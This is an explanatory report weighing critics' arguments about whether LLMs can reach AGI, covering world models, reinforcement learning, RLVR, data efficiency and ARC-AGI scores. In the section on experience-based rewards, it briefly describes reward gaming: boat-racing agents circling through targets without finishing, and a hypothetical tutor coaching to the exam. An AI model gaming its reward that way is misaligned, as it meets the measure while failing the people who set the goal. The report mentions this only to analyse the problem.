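The same freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoder produces identical numbers for every clip. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. The slow copy helps prevent this, and some versions add a penalty when the embeddings vary too little. LLMs don't have this problem because the tokens they predict are fixed in advance.

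For planning, the predictor takes the embedding of the present situation and a proposed action, and predicts the embedding of the next situation. A robot can then compare plans without moving. It encodes a camera image of the scene and a photograph of the goal, runs many candidate sequences of actions through the predictor, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again, so one bad prediction need not ruin the attempt.

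### The robot experiments

Meta tested this method in V-JEPA 2, which it published in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, with data on how the arms had moved. They used the system to control arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

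With V-JEPA 2, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. With Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, the rates were 15% and 10%. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. Choosing each action took about four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and the arms never completed the task. This is the most direct evidence for LeCun's claim that planning is easier in a compressed space, although it comes from his former team and covers only one video generator.

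The success rates come from ten attempts per task in each laboratory. People did part of the planning by supplying pictures of intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the cup. The system was sensitive to the camera's position, which the researchers adjusted by hand. A year later, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle showed current models were still brittle.

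AMI Labs has published little about its own systems. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that the company was still doing research and had no plans to announce products or timelines (Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*). The clearest later result is a November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku on how a model could work out what would have happened if it had acted differently under the same conditions (described in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT*, 2026).

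The preprint's method uses the observed outcome of one action to correct a model's predictions for other actions, without retraining. For example, if a boat heads east and an unknown current pushes it 3 kilometres south of where the model predicted, the same error can be used to estimate where the boat would have ended up had it headed north. In the simplest case, the prediction for the northern route is also shifted 3 kilometres south. In four physics simulators, the method raised the share of variation that the model could account for from 38–46% to 86–96%.

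The method works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions, and the preprint is not yet peer-reviewed. It also contains a proof that limits LeCun's own programme. A world model trained only on what actually happened lacks the information to tell a bad decision from bad luck by itself, however much data it has, so training it to predict the results of actions is not enough.

### Do LLMs already have world models?

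LeCun's third premise is that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. One way to test this is to look for a model of the world inside a network that has learned only to predict sequences. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the first network's activations. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) reports that later probes recovered the board with over 99% accuracy.

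A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations to represent a different position. Its predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network had learned a model of the board and relied on it, although Othello has only 64 squares and its rules never change.

A later experiment with a city map had worse results. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, and the models learned to give almost perfect directions. But the map the researchers reconstructed from those directions included streets that could not exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes formed better maps, perhaps because they had seen a wider variety of turns.

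So predicting sequences can produce an accurate world model, but good predictions do not guarantee one. Both experiments used small networks trained on a single subject, so they are a poor guide to how often a modern LLM has an accurate model, as in the Othello experiment, and how often it predicts well without one, as in the New York experiment. The difference would show up mainly when circumstances change, such as when a street closes.

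Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make the case against LLMs with a game called FLUX, whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents inside it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79% of their games. LLMs playing from text won 11%, and often made illegal moves or lost track of the game's state. But the agents, unlike the LLMs, had practised the game and could see its exact state, so the result does not show how much of the gap comes from the lack of a world model. An LLM that can program might also write such a simulator itself.

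Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, including long ones, must have learned a model of its environment. This supports one half of LeCun's third premise. The proof also shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent must choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose the first goal when k is large and the second when k is small, switching at about k = 70. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, without looking inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions recovers the rest of the model, and the estimates get more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals get longer.

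The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of an environment whose rules stay fixed, and an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have such a model. Within those limits, LeCun is right that capable planning requires a world model. But the theorem applies to any agent, however its developers trained it, so an LLM that became reliable enough at a broad range of long tasks would have to contain a world model of those tasks. The theorem doesn't show whether training on text and software will produce such an LLM.

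Developers can also train LLMs directly to predict the consequences of actions. The Qwen Team (2026) did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, using more than 10 million records of software agents working in seven settings, including web browsers, Android phones and command lines. The model receives the history so far and the agent's next action, and writes out what the computer will show. For example, it can predict that a Python script will run out of memory, or what will appear after a tap on "Buy Now". Agents that practised in these simulations improved more than agents that practised only in real environments.

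The Qwen Team built the test on which its model beat leading LLMs, so that ranking needs independent confirmation. Even so, the work contradicts, at least for software, LeCun's unqualified claim that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. He said in Seoul that a system needs this ability to act in "the real world or the digital world", and his claim about LLMs now looks much weaker for the digital world than for the physical one.

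Dubois goes further and argues that an LLM is already a restricted kind of world model. A world model has a set of possible states, a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state. For an LLM, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the rule is that the token goes on the end. This is correct but proves little, because the rule would be the same for a program that added tokens at random. As Dubois acknowledges, everything the LLM has learned lies in how it selects the next token.

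More usefully, he points out that researchers can move from LLMs towards JEPA in small steps. They can train a model to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, and then its own next internal state, all using ordinary text. JEPA can also use a transformer. V-JEPA 2, for example, cuts video into patches and processes them much as an LLM processes tokens. If LeCun's approach succeeds, it could reuse much of the hardware and software built for LLMs, which would let people use it at full scale sooner.

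### How mature the research is

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models* that different groups use the term "world model" to mean different things. Some mean a predictor that helps a robot to plan, and others mean a program that generates scenes for people or software agents to explore. Google's Genie 3, which is of the second kind, turns a written description into a realistic interactive environment, but agents can stay in it for only a few minutes and can do little more than walk and jump. World Labs, a start-up co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, said that the output of both Genie 3 and its own video model is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

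Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and could improve on it by collecting far more text that people had already written. World models may take longer to reach wide use, because they need recordings that mostly do not exist yet, such as first-person video of ordinary tasks. To get this video, start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

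Data that also records which action caused each change is even scarcer. Dubois estimates that there are about 10^9 samples, compared with 10^13 tokens of internet text. V-JEPA 2 may need less of this data because it learns mostly from ordinary video and uses recorded actions only at the end of training. This was enough for moving cups and boxes, but nobody has shown that it is enough for repairing a car.

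Zidan and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Errors build up as a world model predicts further ahead, so LeCun's objection to LLMs also applies to world models. Systems that work in simulation often do worse in reality, and researchers have no agreed way to compare world models.

The field has attracted large investments. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion (Tech Times), and World Labs had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026 (The Indian Express, *Why AMD is buying World Labs*). In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). AMD will pay in shares and expects to complete the purchase by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*).

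These sums are weak evidence that world models will lead to AGI. World Labs already sells a product, Marble, that creates 3D environments, and AMD has commercial reasons to support a company whose models can show off its chips. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. The funding still matters for a forecast because it lets researchers test the idea on a larger scale even if the leading LLM companies lose interest.

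### Does AGI need physical competence?

An AGI defined by intellectual work doesn't need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher, just as a paralysed lawyer can still do legal work. The 90th-percentile definition excludes occupations that are mainly physical, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't require an AGI to have a body. OpenAI's definition is less clear on this point, because much economically valuable work is manual.

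LeCun instead wants systems that understand the world as intuitively as babies come to. Like some other critics of the term AGI, he denies that human intelligence is general. He told Fortune, in an interview that De Agostini relayed in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026), that world models would gradually displace LLMs from their dominant role. He also described the work of AMI Labs as AI for the physical world, which "isn't about language". In Seoul he acknowledged that current systems do well at coding and mathematics, which are intellectual work. One could accept what he says about cats, children and cars and still expect LLMs to do most office work.

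Physical understanding could still matter for intellectual work. An engineer has to judge whether a bracket will bend, and a chemist has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Some of this knowledge is in textbooks and simulation software, which an LLM can use, but people learn some of it only by handling things. Supporters of world models also claim that a better grasp of cause and effect would help with abstract planning, such as planning a product launch in a new market. If they are right, LLM agents should keep failing at long projects even when every step takes place on a computer. Such failures would be much stronger evidence against LLMs as a route to AGI than the lack of a robot that can match a 10-year-old.

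## Learning from experience and from little data

A model trained on video as well as text would still be learning from recordings of what people did. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on it, think the main fault of LLMs is that they learn mostly from records of human thought and very little from the results of their own actions. A separate criticism is that LLMs need far more examples than people do.

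Critics often say both that large language models don't learn from experience and that they need too much data, but a system can have one problem without the other. AlphaZero learned chess from its own experience, with no human games, but it played about 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

### What the driving comparison measures

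A learner in Florida must complete 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence. Transformer compares this with the 200 million miles Waymo has driven on real roads, plus billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner would cover 1,500 miles, so Waymo has driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning speed. Waymo's total includes the miles its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers, so it is a poor measure of how many they needed to reach that point. Waymo also has to meet a higher standard than a driving test. And the learner's 50 hours leave out everything she knew before she got into the car. By 16 she has spent about 80,000 waking hours finding out how objects move and what other people are likely to do. If those hours count as practice, and Waymo's miles count as 6.7 million hours,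 the ratio falls to about 80.

Evolution makes the comparison even less certain. Babies a few minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better than machines only at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world", not at learning in general. On this view, a driver's hours of practice leave out what evolution contributed over millions of years, and nobody knows how many hours of training that would equal.

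The size of the genome suggests a limit on what evolution contributed. Human DNA holds less than 800 megabytes of information, whereas the weights of GPT-3 take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution could have passed on preferences, a brain layout and a good way of learning, but it could hardly have passed on as much detailed knowledge as a trained network holds. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning than language models do.

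The gap looks about as large for language as for driving. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. But Llama 3 also learned some law, chemistry and programming from those tokens, in several languages. People do seem to learn from less data, but the difference can't be reduced to a single number.

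### How a program learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, training makes the agent more likely to take the actions that led to more reward. Learning is difficult because a reward may come long after the action that led to it. In chess, it comes only when the game ends.

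Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out one solution in the 1980s, called temporal difference learning. The agent also learns a value V for each situation, which estimates the reward still to come. After each step, the training program computes

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and r is any reward received on the way. (The full version gives distant rewards less weight.) Suppose the agent values its position at 0.5 and, one step later, at 0.7, with no reward in between. Then δ is 0.2, and training raises the estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. According to Transformer, researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

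AlphaZero, which Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind first described in 2017, began with random weights and the rules of the game. Its network took in a position and produced two outputs. One was a probability p for each legal move, and the other was a value v between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search program used the network to look through about 800 possible continuations. This gave an improved set of move probabilities, π, and AlphaZero chose its move from those. Once the game had ended with a result z, training adjusted the weights to reduce

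(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first term pulls the network's value towards the actual result, and the second pulls its first guess about each move towards what the search found. A better network made the next search better, so the practice games improved as the player did. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then a leading chess program. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

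Chess suits this method because a computer can simulate it perfectly, a game takes little time, and nobody disputes who won. A lawyer deciding whether to settle a case can't replay the negotiation a million times, may wait a year for the result, and may owe a good result to luck. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They say this is why the field largely abandoned the approach in favour of human data, which covered a huge variety of tasks from the start.

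### The case for an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the field should now combine the breadth of LLMs with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. They claim that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that this data does not contain new theorems or inventions. They also argue that a model would outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data, whereas an agent that learns from experience meets harder and more informative situations as it improves.

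Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, about 1,000 for each human proof, by working with a program that checks proofs.

For work that no program can check, Silver and Sutton propose rewarding a model according to the consequences of its actions. At present, an expert typically reads a model's answer and judges whether it looks good, so the model can't learn a strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognise. Under their proposal, a model that suggested a cake recipe would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A separate network would choose which measurements count towards each user's goal,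 and the user's satisfaction would correct that network over time.

A reward of this kind can go wrong even when the measurement is accurate. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents in a boat-racing game learned to score by driving in circles through the targets and never finished the race. A tutor rewarded for exam results might likewise prepare students for the exam without teaching them much Spanish. Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback would often catch such problems before they became serious, but they don't guarantee it.

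Experience in the real world is also slow. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because a computer can check a proof very quickly, but nobody can run 100 million drug trials. Silver and Sutton mention this delay as a possible safety benefit, since it would limit how fast AI could improve itself. It is also a problem for their programme, because outside games and software an agent will have to learn from much less experience than AlphaZero had.

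The 2025 essay that Sutton co-wrote says that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation. But when he founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Anyone who cites Sutton in a forecast should say which statement they mean, because the two imply opposite answers about whether the main ingredients already exist.

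Sutton also argues that LLMs cannot make real discoveries. He says discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that purely generative AI lacks the evaluation step (The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*). This fairly describes a model that has only been pre-trained. It applies much less to an LLM that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, because running the program evaluates each attempt.

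Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source (Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*). Patel had already replied to a similar comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, after interviewing Sutton in 2025. He said that burning fossil fuels did not put civilisation on a dead-end track, even though they will run out. He thinks imitation can give a model the knowledge it needs to start learning from results, and he expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's ideas. The history of Go gives his view some support. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games and still beat the world's best players in 2016, a year before AlphaZero showed that a program could learn without human games.

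### What RLVR adds to an LLM

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the part of LLM training closest to what Sutton and Silver want. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. The two successes are each 0.75 above it, so training makes their steps more likely. The six failures are each 0.25 below it, so training makes their steps less likely.

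If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once in eight. RLVR therefore depends on pre-training to make good attempts reasonably common. AlphaZero could start from random moves because some randomly played chess games end in checkmate, which gave it wins and losses to learn from, whereas random text almost never forms a proof.

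This dependence is behind a dispute about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

RLVR can make a model more useful while narrowing what it can do. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RLVR, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could solve only A.

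Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

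One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Answers in the American AIME mathematics contest, a popular test for LLMs, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore used another LLM to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the model trained with RLVR stayed ahead on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed. Their result depends on how well the second LLM can check reasoning.

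Other researchers say that the experiments behind the pessimistic view used too little training. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the chance of solving a problem within many attempts stayed the same or fell after training, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

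Later experiments used artificial tasks so that the researchers knew exactly what a model had learned before RLVR began. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two operations in a row. The model could then chain more than two, which it had never practised. Ordinary training on correct examples of the same problems did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when the practice problems were just beyond what it could already do and pre-training had given it at least a little exposure to the relevant material.

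On this evidence, RLVR can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, but it is bad at teaching skills or concepts the model lacks entirely. This also fits the earlier result that reinforcement learning failed to teach advanced mathematics to the model Li, Zeller and colleagues had trained on elementary-school text. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones and received much less reinforcement learning, so frontier models may have different limits.

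For most paid work, the dispute matters less than it seems. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an error at any step ruins the job. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time finishes about six jobs in a million. At 90%, it finishes about a third of them. An employer would call that a new ability, even if the model could already do every step some of the time. The dispute matters more for discovery, where a model may need an idea it would not have produced in any number of attempts.

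Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) claim in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that LLMs reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have exact rules to build on. If they are right, RLVR has made the most progress where progress was easiest, and its success there is weak evidence of how well it would work in law or management. The philosopher Toby Ord has also estimated that another increase in this kind of training as large as the last one would take an impractical amount of computing power.

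### The laboratories and what they have published

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II.

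The evidence for Ineffable's approach still comes from Silver and his colleagues' work at DeepMind. The most relevant recent work is an October 2025 paper in *Nature* by a team that included Silver and Junhyuk Oh, who now leads reinforcement learning at Ineffable. They had a program search for its own learning rule by training many agents on Atari games. The rule it found beat rules designed by people, and it also worked well on games not used in the search. This suggests that computers could take over some of the search for better learning methods. However, the tasks were video games with a score, and Ineffable has yet to show how it will move beyond such tasks. Transformer expects the company to go without a product for quite some time.

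Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, is more directly concerned with efficiency. It hopes eventually to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations as it goes. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Sutton's design for such an agent, called OaK, gives every weight its own learning rate, which the agent also learns (Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025)).

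Most of OaK is still a plan, but one part has good published support. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new if training goes on long enough. They kept networks learning by continually resetting a few of the least-used units, a method they call continual backpropagation. Sutton now says the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The paper doesn't establish that, because it dealt mainly with learning new things and not with retaining old ones.

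Other researchers try to get more out of limited data without replacing LLMs. Kim and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They matched the standard method with about a fifth of the data by combining several models and penalizing large weights more strongly than usual. However, they worked with only 200 million tokens, and a fivefold saving is small compared with how much more data an LLM needs than a child. Belova and colleagues would instead improve the data, training small specialist models on textbooks and on exercises generated from explicit maps of a field's concepts, but this is mostly a proposal.

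### Would continual learning be enough without efficiency?

Some sceptics argue that continual learning would not produce AGI unless the system also came close to human data efficiency. Suppose an assistant could safely update its weights every night but needed 2,500 times as many examples as a person. If a new clerk could learn an office's filing rules from ten corrections, the assistant would need 25,000. At five corrections a day, that would take nearly 14 years, and the rules would have changed by then.

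The figure of 2,500 comes from AlphaStar. The sceptics credit AlphaStar with 60,000 years of practice against itself, and generously assume that a human professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23.3 years in total. The ratio is about 2,570. With a more realistic 10,000 hours of human practice, it would be more than 50,000.

The figure for AlphaStar also depends on what is counted. When DeepMind announced an early version in January 2019, it said that each agent had experienced up to 200 years of play, so the 60,000 years are presumably a total for the many agents that trained against one another. Dividing a single agent's 200 years by the professional's 23 gives a ratio of about 9, but that agent had learned only a restricted form of the game and could not have improved without its opponents. These ratios also leave out the human games that AlphaStar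 was trained on before it practised, and they don't measure how quickly an LLM learns. After pre-training, an LLM can often pick up a new format or procedure from a few examples in its context window, though it does much worse with concepts that are new to it.

A second reply is that software has to learn a skill only once. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a trade and an AI system needs 2.5 million. If the developer then runs a million copies of the system, that works out to 2.5 hours of practice per copy. With anything over 2,500 copies, the system needs less practice per worker than people do. Human skill can't be copied like this, so every apprentice has to start from the beginning. For common and stable skills such as bookkeeping, poor data efficiency may therefore only make training more expensive.

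Copying helps much less when the examples don't exist. A developer can generate millions of programming problems but not millions of hostile takeovers, or enough cases of a disease that appeared last month. It also doesn't help with knowledge that only one office needs, because nobody else shares the cost of training. AI research falls in between. Each new question offers few examples to learn from, but many of the experiments run entirely on computers, where an inefficient learner can get plenty of practice.

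## Solving unfamiliar problems

A learner with few examples of a new problem has to rely on what it learned from other problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, think neural networks do this badly. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus says he has argued since 1998 that networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it.

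Statisticians call that range, together with how often each kind of example occurs in it, a distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model trained on and the one it faces in use. A small version of one of Marcus's early examples shows the problem. A simple network trains to return four-digit binary numbers unchanged, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When it then receives 1111, it returns 1110.

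The error occurs because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last digit was always 0 in the training data, so the weights that carry it never changed, and the network learned to write 0 in the last place whatever it received. Both "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit every training example, but people choose the first rule because it is simpler.

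Chollet draws a related distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A model trained on thousands of tasks can have thousands of skills and still be bad at learning the next one. In a podcast interview that Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years by drawing attention and money to them.

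These claims are hard to test on an LLM because its training data covers so much that outsiders can rarely tell what it leaves out. A critic could call every problem the model solves familiar and every problem it fails unfamiliar, and no result could prove the critic wrong. A fair test has to specify which problems count as unfamiliar before anyone sees the results.

### Apple's puzzles

Sceptics made much of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a study that Apple published in June 2025. It tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, on puzzles of gradually increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so seven discs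 take 127 moves and eight take 255.

The models solved puzzles with few discs, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight. By Marcus's reading, Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight. Random errors alone would not produce such a sudden drop. A model that solved 80% of seven-disc puzzles and made errors at a constant rate per move would solve about 64% of eight-disc ones (0.8^(255/127) ≈ 0.64). Giving the models the solution procedure did not help. Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or OpenAI's o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

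Critics objected that the researchers had tested the ability to produce long outputs more than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models nearly always succeeded when they had to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had not run out of space. With ten discs, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. The critics had a stronger case on another puzzle, River Crossing. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out, the researchers had included starting positions that have no solution, and failing on those is not evidence of poor reasoning.

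Marcus accepts that many people also fail with eight discs. He argues that this doesn't excuse LLMs, because an AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That standard is reasonable, but an LLM that can write and run a program to solve the puzzle already goes a long way towards meeting it.

The study provides less evidence about unfamiliar problems than either side assumed, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science and its solution is widely available online. The study showed that the models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure by hand. Those models are now obsolete, and testing current ones on the same puzzles would reveal little about how they handle new problems. Better evidence on newer models comes from puzzles whose solutions nobody has published.

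### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Some of the tasks stay private so that developers can't train on them. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, made the tasks harder by combining several rules in one puzzle.

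The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that later that year a team called NVARC won the ARC Prize competition with 24%, and the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task. It also reports that the company Poetiq reached 54%, at $30 a task, by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its candidate solutions. By September 2026 the top score was about 95%.

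ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover what the controls do and even work out what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that its designers wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines learn, so the score depends on the number of actions. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

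up to a maximum of 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore earns 25%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while the best of the leading models scored 0.37%, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.5%. The gap is large, but the scale exaggerates it because the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical player would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

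OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of managing context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Is the model or the set-up being credited?

Astra has the same weights in both set-ups, but the surrounding program, which developers call a harness, is different. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. OpenAI's version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long.

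OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these features matter. GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

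For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, well above its best result in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

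When a harness contains the solution, it deserves the credit for the score, because the people who built it did the hard part. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's harness contains no knowledge of any game and only lets the model retain its own reasoning, as every human player can, so the 99.9% score fairly measures what the whole system can learn. The standard score better measures whether the model can select what to remember without help, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

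With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. The result is evidence against the broad claim that LLMs need far more experience than people to learn anything new, at least when their thinking between moves isn't counted.

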